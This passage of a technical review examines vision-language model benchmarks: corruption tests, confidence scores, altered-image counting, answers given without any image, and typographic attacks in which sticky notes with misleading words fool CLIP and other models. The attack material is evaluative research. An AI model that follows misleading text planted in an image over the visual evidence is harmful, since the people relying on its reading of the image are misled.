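For some questions, though, a flip changes the correct answer. If a cup stands to the left of a plate, it stands to the right in the mirror image. The benchmark scores every reply against the original answer, and the paper describes no relabelling, so a model that reads the mirrored picture correctly will get this question wrong. If 5% of the questions depended on left and right, even a perfect model would lose five points. Mirroring also reverses any writing in the picture. Inverting the colours, which lowered scores by 10.1 points, causes the same problem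 for questions about colour, because a white cat becomes a black one.

Some of the loss may still be real fragility, but the published averages can't separate it from correct answers marked wrong. A tester could leave out the questions whose answers a flip changes, but keeping them and swapping their reference answers would be more informative, because they would then test whether the model's answer changes when it should.

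### What happens to the probabilities

A model can keep the same answer while becoming much less sure of it. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this by comparing the probabilities that models give to each answer option before and after corruption. Its test, Bench-C, has 849 multiple-choice questions, selected from 4,000 candidates partly for variety and partly because corruption made three small VLMs change their answers. The paper tests 13 models using 19 corruptions at five severities.

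Their score starts from the gap C between the model's confidence in its chosen option and the correctness of that choice (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A right answer with 70% confidence has a gap of 0.3, and a wrong one with 60% confidence has a gap of 0.6. S measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, from 0 when one option has everything to 1 when all options are equal. If Δ stands for the change that corruption causes, and $[x]_+$ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the Robustness Alignment Score is

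$$\mathrm{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

The first penalty applies when a model's confidence fits the facts less well and its probabilities also become more concentrated. The second applies when the fit improves but the probabilities spread out. In these invented examples, option A is right:

| Clean: A, B, C, D | Corrupted: A, B, C, D | Answer | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
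| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | right → right | −0.30 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.03, 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 | right → wrong | −0.85 |
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.16, 0.16 | wrong → right | −0.05 |

Accuracy does not reflect the loss of confidence in the first row. In the third row, accuracy rises while the score falls. Sui and colleagues emphasise this pattern, in which mild corruption can raise accuracy while the probabilities become less reliable. But the third row also shows a weakness in the score, which falls even though the probability of the right answer rises from 0.20 to 0.35. A standard measure, such as the logarithm of that probability, would count this as an improvement. Some of the conflict between accuracy and reliability may therefore come from how the score is defined.

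Each of the 13 models lost accuracy on average across all corruptions and severities, by between 4.0 and 11.5 points, so any gains must be limited to particular conditions. On MMBench, Saxena and colleagues saw gains of only 0.1 to 0.2 points from a few mild corruptions, and they caution that these gains may be noise.

In Bench-C, corruption turned 23.2% of right answers wrong and 10.0% of wrong answers right. These rates don't apply to ordinary questions, because Bench-C's questions were chosen for their sensitivity to corruption.

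The probabilities add little to a comparison between models. When an answer stayed right, the model's confidence in it fell by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Ranking the 13 models by RAS instead of by lost accuracy leaves eight in the same place and moves none by more than two places. RAS is more useful for finding individual answers that stayed right but with low confidence. When a model's probabilities aren't available, a tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. In a small trial on Qwen3-VL-Plus, this gave a score of −0.036, compared with −0.037 from the model's own probabilities.

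### Where the visual information gets lost

A wrong answer about a clear image can arise because the image encoder missed something or because the language model failed to use it. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, tried to tell these cases apart in several older open models. They trained linear probes on the output of the image encoder, on the output of the projection (the layer that converts image vectors into a form the language model can use), and on the output of the language model. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent, with the accuracy of its written answers in the last column:

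| Task | Chance | Image encoder | Projection | Language model | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 6.6 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 6.6 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Counting up to four | 25.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Above, below, left or right | 25.0 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

The outputs of the encoder and the projection both contain the dog's breed, but the language model mostly fails to use it. Chandhok and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, since only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA were about dog breeds. Increasing the language model from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters raised the later LLaVA-NEXT's score on breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, still about 40 points below the probe of its encoder.

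Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoder for errors on spatial relations because its probe got only 50.2%, but that conclusion doesn't follow. LLaVA's written answers were right 63.0% of the time, while a text-only language model given the same questions got 25.6%, about the same as guessing. LLaVA's language model receives the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must contain more spatial information than the probe found. The probe was given the average of all the image patch vectors, and averaging may have discarded much of that information.

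Chandhok and colleagues also suggest that a model can seem robust to image damage because visual information wasn't reaching its answers properly in the first place. They added noise, blur and snow to the pictures of common objects. The probe of LLaVA-1.5's encoder lost 6.0 points, but the written answers lost only 2.8. For BLIP-2, the probe lost 2.8 points and the written answers went from 38.0% to 38.2%. An accuracy drop of zero is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy on clean images and the visual gain.

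### True but irrelevant content

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pictures with true but irrelevant additions. These leave the evidence intact, whereas blur and noise make it harder to see. In one example, three circles with radii 3, 2 and 1 touch each other, and the task is to find the area of the triangle formed by their centres, which is 6. The distractor is a 30° angle drawn inside the largest circle, away from the triangle. A model that mistakes it for an angle of the triangle will calculate ½ × 5 × 4 × sin 30° = 5.

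Distract-Bench has 506 questions from MathVision, MathVista and MMMU, three collections of mathematical and academic problems with images. People designed the first 100 distractors. GPT-5.5 used these as examples for writing further editing instructions, and an image generator carried them out. Experts then checked every picture and removed those in which the distractor was false, relevant to the question or likely to change the answer.

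The main comparison is between ordinary VLMs and versions of the same models with further training in step-by-step reasoning. For example, MMR1, Vision-R1 and OpenVLThinker are reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last two columns give the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that mention the distractor. All figures are percentages except the drop, which is in percentage points.

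| | Original image | With distractor | Drop | Mentioned in right answers | Mentioned in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 33.8 |
| MMR1 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 | 27.3 | 44.0 |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1 | 66.0 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 32.6 |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 | 21.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 35.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 | 32.2 | 67.7 |
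| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 53.4 |

With distractors, all six reasoning versions lost more accuracy than the models they came from, but they don't seem to be more fragile in general. Sun and colleagues also applied ordinary corruptions to the same 506 questions and compared relative robustness, which is accuracy afterwards divided by accuracy before. On average, the reasoning versions kept 1.3 percentage points more of their accuracy than the ordinary versions under corruption, and 5.0 points less with distractors.

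The evidence that reasoning makes models less robust is fairly good for the Qwen2.5 family and weaker beyond it. The two Qwen3 models had net losses of about 6 and 20 questions, so their results alone are weak evidence. Five of the six comparisons share one base model. Newer models did better with or without reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking lost less accuracy than the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL, and GPT-5 lost less than GPT-4o.

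Sun and colleagues also conclude that distractors often enter the reasoning and lead to the wrong answer. Wrong answers mention distractors much more often than right ones, but a model may mention a distractor when answering a question it would have got wrong anyway. About 11.3% of GPT-5's replies were wrong and mentioned the distractor, while its accuracy fell by only 3.6 points. A stricter analysis would count mentions only among questions the model got right with the original picture.

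The drops also don't measure the effect of ordinary clutter. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for distractors that lead to a specific wrong answer, and suggested drawing them in bright red. Stray objects in real photographs are rarely so misleading. The researchers acknowledge that their edits may not cover the variety of real distractions.

### Reworded questions and reordered options

VLM-RobustBench, Bench-C and Distract-Bench all change the picture but keep the question's wording and the order of the options the same. A model that understands the question and one that depends on its exact phrasing would therefore get the same results if they reacted the same way to the picture. Sui and colleagues state that their conclusions hold only for a fixed order of options.

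Order can matter a great deal, as with Gemini's preference for the first of two images on CompoSET. To detect such a preference in a four-option question, a tester can ask it four times, rotating the options by one place each time, and give credit only if all four answers are right. A model that always answers "A" scores 0% under this rule, compared with 25% under ordinary scoring when the right answers are evenly spread over the letters. A model that guesses at random passes one time in 256. The tester has to compare the content of the chosen options, not their letters, because the right option's letter changes with each rotation.

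For wording, Sun and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They ran MathVista's 1,000 questions with three different instructions: to reason step by step, to give only the answer in a set format, or to write out a solution. These are the accuracies in percent for four of their eight models:

| | Step by step | Answer only | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | 72.0 | 71.9 | 71.2 |
| MMR1 | 68.8 | 60.6 | 69.6 |
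| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.0 | 69.8 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 80.2 | 80.3 | 79.9 |

Across the three instructions, MMR1's results vary by 9.0 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 7.6, which is more than the drop many corruptions cause. The answer-only instruction also discourages the model from reasoning, so the test measures more than the effect of rewording. The other two instructions are closer in meaning, and switching between them changes each of these four models' results by less than a point.

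Nor do these averages reveal how often answers change. If a model scores a% with one wording and b% with another, the share of questions on which it goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right can be anything from

$$|a-b|\quad\text{to}\quad\min(a+b,\;200-a-b)$$

percent. For MM-Eureka's 72.0 and 71.9, that is between 0.1% and 56.1%. Saxena and colleagues counted the actual changes for corruptions. At low strength on MMBench, average accuracy fell by only 0.74 points, but 1.79% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right. The number of answers that changed was almost four times what the drop in accuracy suggests.

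## Altered and missing images: whether the model uses the picture

A model that hardly uses the picture can pass a corruption test, although measuring its visual gain may reveal this. Testers can also alter a familiar subject so that the usual answer is wrong, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg, or remove the picture and see whether the model answers anyway. In both tests, a model that relies on its language prior will confidently give an answer that the picture doesn't support.

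### Familiar subjects with one detail changed

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, a test that uses altered images. Some earlier tests included the false expectation in the question, such as "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" for a picture in which the cat is smaller. The questions in VLMBias are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", so a wrong answer can't be due to a misleading question.

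The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on seven types of image. These are the models' average accuracies in percent:

| Images | Example of a change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | a bird with three legs | 2.12 |
| Logos | an Adidas logo with four stripes | 6.13 |
| National flags | one star too many | 9.25 |
| Chess pieces | one piece missing from the starting position | 26.25 |
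| Game boards | one row too few | 2.26 |
| Optical illusions | circles that really do differ in size | 50.87 |
| Patterned grids | one cell that breaks the pattern around it | 22.44 |

All five models recognised the unaltered subjects and gave the right counts for them every time. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05% over the seven types, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version. For animals, 94.14% of the wrong answers were the usual number of legs.

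The overall average of 17.05% slightly overstates accuracy on altered images, because half of the optical illusions were originals, for which the well-known answer is right. The models got 78.02% of the original illusions right and 23.74% of the altered ones. Counting only the altered illusions would lower the overall average to 13.17%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, did better on altered illusions (65.91%) than on originals (42.68%), the opposite of what we would expect if it relied on memory.

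Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy was 100% on the original images and 25.11% on the altered ones. The models answered "no" for about a quarter of the altered images and none of the originals, so they sometimes noticed the change. The paper's conclusion that the models can't tell the two apart is therefore a little too strong.

Removing the background raised counting accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. The researchers infer that the background prompts the models to give the familiar answer. But accuracy rose only about half as much as the share of familiar answers fell, so the models often replaced familiar answers with other wrong ones. Some of the gain may also have come from redrawing flags, boards and other drawn images quite differently to remove the background, which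 could have made the parts easier to count.

### Memory or poor counting?

If a model answers that a five-legged dog has four legs, it may be ignoring what it detected in the picture, or it may be unable to count the legs, in which case four is a sensible guess. The perfect scores on unaltered pictures can't distinguish between these explanations, because memory alone would produce those scores.

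Vo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small generative VLM, to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifiers were right 95.26% of the time using the image encoder's output and 89.08% using the last layer of the language model. The model's own answers were right 49.71% of the time, about the same as guessing, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The researchers conclude that memorised knowledge in the language model overrides the visual evidence.

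The experiment has two weaknesses. An image generator made the five-legged animals by adding a leg to existing pictures, so the classifiers may have partly detected traces of the editing. The model was also only 65.52% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, a task with no familiar answer to remember, so poor counting probably explains some of its errors.

An experiment with o4-mini also suggests that memory isn't the only problem. The researchers showed it a normal animal and a five-legged one, both correctly labelled, and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number of legs fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%, because most of its answers were now other wrong numbers. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, but this isn't clear evidence of counting, since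 68 of the 91 test animals had five legs and always answering "five" would have scored 75%.

Models trained to count or point at objects did better. Moondream-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, scored 74.36% on the animals, which suggests that the larger models' failures aren't due to unclear pictures.

### Newer models on CounterCount

A test can reduce the effect of poor counting by keeping the numbers small. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images. Each pair shows an ordinary subject and the same subject with a different number of some part, such as a giraffe with five heads. The main test offers four options, including the correct count and the usual one.

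The 16 models tested include GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. With reasoning switched off, average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest model score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, had the highest model score on altered images, 64.6%. People scored 98.9% on ordinary images and 97.5% on altered ones. These figures come from majority votes of 25 screened annotators, so a typical person might do slightly worse.

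When models answered incorrectly on altered images, they gave the usual count 77% of the time. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would have produced 33%, so this is good evidence of a prior toward the usual count. But difficulty with counting also matters, since accuracy on altered images was 69% when the right answer was two and 20% when it was seven or more. On ordinary images, accuracy didn't decline as the count rose, which fits the idea that models can answer those questions from memory.

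The models were much more likely to give the usual count when a part was missing (64% to 67% of the time) than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%). Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. In ordinary photographs, a leg that seems to be missing is usually hidden from view, so the usual count is correct and relying on prior knowledge is often reasonable. However, CounterCount's human reviewers checked that the edited parts were clearly visible.

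The rise from 17.05% on VLMBias to 49.5% on CounterCount doesn't measure progress, because the tests differ. Most VLMBias edits add or remove just one element, and some questions involve large counts, such as the lines on a Go board. The answer options aren't the main reason for the difference, since CounterCount's average without them was still 46.8%. GPT-5 and Grok-4, the most recent models Vo and colleagues tested on VLMBias, scored 30.72% and 17.71%. GPT-5's lead came largely from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%, compared with 4.76% on animals.

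Alzahrani and colleagues tried four ways to improve accuracy on the altered images:

| Change | Models tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | 4.3 |
| Switch on reasoning | 4 | 3.8 |
| Increase the model's attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 |

These gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people. The attention result is also a best case, because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Blurring and adjusting attention both require someone to mark the relevant parts of the image first. The warning is much easier to use, but the models' average accuracy with it was still only 53.8%, compared with 97.8% for people given the same warning.

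Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general term, such as "animal" instead of "parrot", made almost no difference. The models therefore seem to use the picture more to identify the parrot than to count its legs, and then give the number that parrots usually have.

### Confident descriptions of absent images

Removing the image tests more clearly whether a model recognises that it lacks evidence. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them without any image. Gemini 3 Pro answered that the plate was from Texas and read "BYR 3342". When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

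The researchers call such a description a mirage. All the models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate for most models to between 90% and 100%. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' chat products than when the researchers used the models directly through a programming interface.

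These rates depend on GPT-5's judgment of whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Responses that did neither counted as mirages, so the rates could include some confident answers that didn't describe an image.

Such answers could be dangerous in medicine. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image. The model often diagnosed serious conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's upload failed and the software still reported an attachment, the patient could receive a similar answer.

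*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples. Miah lowered the rate to 7.5% by using CLIP to check whether the image matches the question before releasing an answer. This check can catch a missing or mistaken upload, but it can't determine whether a model uses an image that does match.

### The mirage score and chance

Confident answers without an image would matter less to testers if they were usually wrong. But when Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy. This share is the mirage score:

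$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}\times 100\%$$

Guessing also contributes to this score. In the example below, two models answer four-option questions, so chance accuracy is 25%. The last column subtracts 25 from both accuracies before dividing. All figures are percentages.

| | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Mirage score above chance |
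|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 25 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Model B | 80 | 50 | 62.5 | 45.5 |

Models A and B have the same mirage score, although without images model A does no better than guessing and model B can answer many questions from the text. A model that answers every question correctly with the image and guesses without it would have a mirage score of 25% on this test, and 50% on a test of yes-or-no questions. Asadi and colleagues report that medical benchmarks had the highest mirage scores. One of the three, VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of yes-or-no questions, so its format may explain part of this result.

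The paper gives enough detail to make the correction for three models on three benchmarks. The version of MMMU-Pro used here has four options per question, and the two medical benchmarks have five. The figures are percentages:

| | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Mirage score above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
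| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |

The correction lowers the scores by 11 to 22 points, but every model still performs well above chance without images. The figures conflict with the paper's claim that accuracy without images was always greater than the improvement from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA, its gain was also larger than its score without images.

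How much the image improves accuracy can vary greatly between subjects. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the gain ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten domains, so one average can't describe how much a model depends on images.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays. Without seeing the X-rays, it beat every frontier model in the comparison on the held-out test questions, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

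The experiment shows that a high score on ReXVQA isn't enough to demonstrate an ability to read X-rays, much as tests of blind captioning models showed for SugarCrepe. The model had trained on the benchmark's own training questions, so it could have picked up patterns in how the questions and options were written. The radiologists presumably had no such preparation, so the result doesn't mean that the model could replace them.

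### Why accuracy falls when a model is told to guess

Testers who want a blind baseline often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with sending the question alone. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told to guess on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the instruction in 23 subject categories, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

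The researchers suggest that when the model answers as if an image were present, it may use hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when deliberately guessing. Mentioning the benchmark's name also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which fits the idea that models have learned benchmark-specific patterns.

But the evidence for two separate ways of working is indirect. The instruction also asked the model to explain its choice, and may have made the model more cautious or changed how it weighed the options. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge they haven't identified the mechanism.

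A blind baseline, which tests the model without the image, can underestimate how well the model can answer from the text alone if every prompt explicitly tells it to guess. Sending the question without mentioning the missing image can also give too low a score, because the model may refuse to answer and a refusal counts as wrong. A tester can reduce both problems by trying several prompts and reporting the highest score.

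### Filtering questions with B-Clean

B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' method for removing questions that models can answer without the image:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training data, then remove the questions it gets right too.
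4. Test the models with images on the remaining questions.

The researchers applied it to three models and skipped the optional third step. It left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, 514 of MedXpertQA's 2,000 and 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042. These are the accuracies with images before and after filtering, in percent:

| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
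| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places in the rankings on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. Asadi and colleagues consider this consistent with the original rankings being partly inflated by answers that didn't depend on the image.

B-Clean also removes many questions that do require the image, because a model can guess the right answer by luck. If three models guess independently on a four-option question, the probability that at least one is right is

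$$1-\left(\tfrac34\right)^3\approx 58\%$$

With ten models, it would be 94%. The share of questions removed therefore grows with every model added, so it is a poor measure of how many questions can be answered from the text.

If only some of the models are used for filtering, the filter also puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, take a test of 400 four-option questions whose text gives no help with the answers. Each can read 160 of the images and guesses on the other 240 questions, getting 60 of those right, so both score 55%. Only A is used for filtering. Without images, it guesses 100 answers correctly, and the filter removes those questions. A can read the images for 120 of the 300 questions left. If it makes the same guesses with an unreadable image as with no image, its guesses on the other 180 are all wrong, and it scores 120 out of 300, or 40%.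 B can also read 120 of the remaining images, but it still guesses correctly on a quarter of the other 180 questions, so it scores 165 out of 300, or 55%.

The 15-point difference between two equally good models comes entirely from the filter. If the filter also removed B's correct guesses, both would score 40%. Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing the filtered scores with those of models that didn't take part in the filtering. A model that takes part but refuses to answer without an image may have the same advantage as B, because the filter removes none of its correct guesses.

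The example also shows how a filtered score can fall below chance, as GPT-5.1's 15.4% does on the five-option MicroVQA, because the filter has removed the questions on which the model's preferred guess was right. The filtered scores therefore do not estimate how often the models can answer correctly from images, and the researchers describe them as relative rather than absolute.

Questions with wrong reference answers may also be more likely to survive the filtering, since a model that correctly infers the answer from the text will be marked wrong. If 5% of MMMU-Pro's questions had wrong reference answers and all of them survived, they would make up about 20% of the filtered test.

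### Does a model ignore an image that is present?

A model that can answer a question without the image might still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

How models are trained is one reason to keep these two questions apart. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* notes that the training data never include missing or mismatched images, so the training loss doesn't depend on what the model does in those cases. Two models could give identical answers whenever the right image is present and behave differently when it is missing. Training also doesn't guarantee that a model uses the image when it is present. If the image adds little information beyond the question, a model that ignores it can still have a nearly minimal loss.

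CounterCount provides direct evidence that models use images at least some of the time. Average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones, so the models must have got both images right in at least 41.1% of pairs on average (91.6 + 49.5 − 100). A model that gave the same count for both images would never get both right, and random guessing would get both right about 6% of the time.

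Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs that a model given an image was answering without using it. They asked models the same questions with and without images. They labelled a response to an image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer or was uncertain without the image.

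They then reworded each question four times and looked for questions that produced both kinds of response to the same image. Using these pairs, they trained linear classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activations while it had the image. For comparison, they trained a simple text classifier on the words of the responses. These are the accuracies in percent, with chance at 50%:

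| | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, activations | 75.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, words | 61.9 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, activations | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, words | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 | 52.2 |

The activations therefore contain some information about the label that the text classifier didn't find in the words. But the label doesn't show whether the model used the image. If an X-ray shows healthy lungs, a model may correctly say so after examining the X-ray and give the same answer when the X-ray is missing. The label can also change when a new wording makes the model refuse to answer without the image, even if it uses the image the same way under both wordings. The classifiers may therefore be partly detecting whether a wording encourages the model to refuse.

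Another set of classifiers used the difference between the activations with and without the image and reached up to 97.4%. This result is less impressive than it seems, because the label depends on the model's response without the image, and activations recorded during that response are likely to reveal whether the model refused.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and doesn't use the visual information. In the other, it forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't in the input and answers from that. If they are right, removing clues from the questions would help only with the first kind.

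Their evidence comes from differences between benchmarks. The classifiers did best on VQA-RAD, where 98% of the questions that led to mirage-like responses seemed to require the image, according to GPT-5 mini. The researchers also measured how much the question's text raises the probability of the correct answer a*, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?":

$$\mathrm{PHI}=\log p(a^*\mid \text{question})-\log p(a^*\mid \text{bare prompt})$$

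For Ovis2.5-2B, this averaged −0.41 on VQA-RAD, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. The text didn't help on VQA-RAD, but the model still gave mirage-like responses there, which the researchers take as a sign that it was relying on imagined visual content. However, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA list the answer options, which alone can make the correct option more probable than it is after a bare prompt. Separating the questions that seemed to need the image from those that didn't also didn't improve the classifiers on these two benchmarks, although the proposed distinction implies that it should.

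Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis and their evidence as correlational. They suggest testing the hypothesis by changing the model's activations directly. A simpler way to check whether a model uses an image is to follow NaturalBench and ask the same question about two images that require different answers, such as a healthy chest X-ray and one that shows pneumonia.

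## Misleading text in images and adversarial perturbations

Corruption tests measure a model's average accuracy on images with accidental damage. In an adversarial test, the tester searches for the most harmful change to each image, and an item counts as correct only if the model answers correctly under every allowed change. The share of such items is the model's worst-case accuracy, which can be far below its average accuracy.

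Suppose an attacker can make any one of ten changes to an image, and each change fools the model on a different tenth of the images. Average accuracy across the changes is 90%, but worst-case accuracy is 0%, because the attacker can choose the change that fools the model on each image.

The measured accuracy depends on how large a change the tester allows and how thoroughly the tester searches for changes that cause errors. Allowing more changes can lower the true worst-case accuracy but not raise it. If the search misses changes that would have caused errors, the measured accuracy can be too high.

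### Handwritten labels

Misleading writing in an image is called a typographic attack, and it can require only a pen and paper. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) includes an example, also reported by The Decoder, in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note saying "iPod". OpenAI regarded the weakness as a peculiarity of CLIP that came from training on images and text together.

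*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tests whether misleading text affects models, using 1,162 photographs that cover 660 object labels. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word, such as a clock with a note saying "taxi". A second version of each photograph, NoSCAM, covers the writing with the colour of the note, and a third, SynthSCAM, puts the word back in a printed font. Since the note is present in all three, a difference in accuracy between NoSCAM and SCAM comes from the writing.

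The model has to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. A dual encoder chooses the one more similar to the image, and a generative VLM answers a question with two options. Guessing would score 50%, so a model below 50% follows the note more often than the object. These are some of the results in percent:

| | No writing | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (RN50x4) | 98.19 | 32.90 | 26.36 |
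| CLIP (ViT-L/14-336) | 99.22 | 33.85 | 26.44 |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | 99.22 | 81.40 | 75.45 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 97.50 | 58.43 | 61.45 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 98.97 | 84.85 | 85.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.14 | 52.02 | 64.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.42 | 81.67 | 83.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 | 90.28 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 | 94.58 |

RN50x4, the version of CLIP used in the 2021 research, chose the word on the note about two times in three. Across all 99 dual encoders, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points when the misleading text was handwritten and 36 points when it was printed. Generative models also lost accuracy, so the weakness isn't peculiar to CLIP, although GPT-4o lost less than three points. The paper's example question lists the object first. If every question used that order, a bias toward the first option would have raised a generative model's score.

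Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that printed words are a reliable substitute for handwritten ones, but their figures only partly support this. Printed words misled dual encoders on 95% of the photographs where handwriting did, but also on many others. For generative models, the overlap was only 62%. Printed words can therefore be used to estimate roughly how much accuracy a generative model will lose to handwriting, but not to predict which photographs will mislead it.

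SCAM isn't a full worst-case test, because it pairs each photograph with one word chosen in advance, while an attacker could try several words and keep the most effective.

### What reduces the effect of the writing

Training data made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten versions of one dual encoder, ViT-B/16, that a single team had trained on different datasets, and accuracy on SCAM ranged from 68.39% to 91.82%. The version trained on an unfiltered web collection scored 88.72%. Another version, trained only on the image-caption pairs from that collection that OpenAI's CLIP rated as the best matches, scored 71.15%. CLIP probably gives a high rating to a picture with its own caption written across it, so this filter may favour examples that teach a model to rely on text in images.

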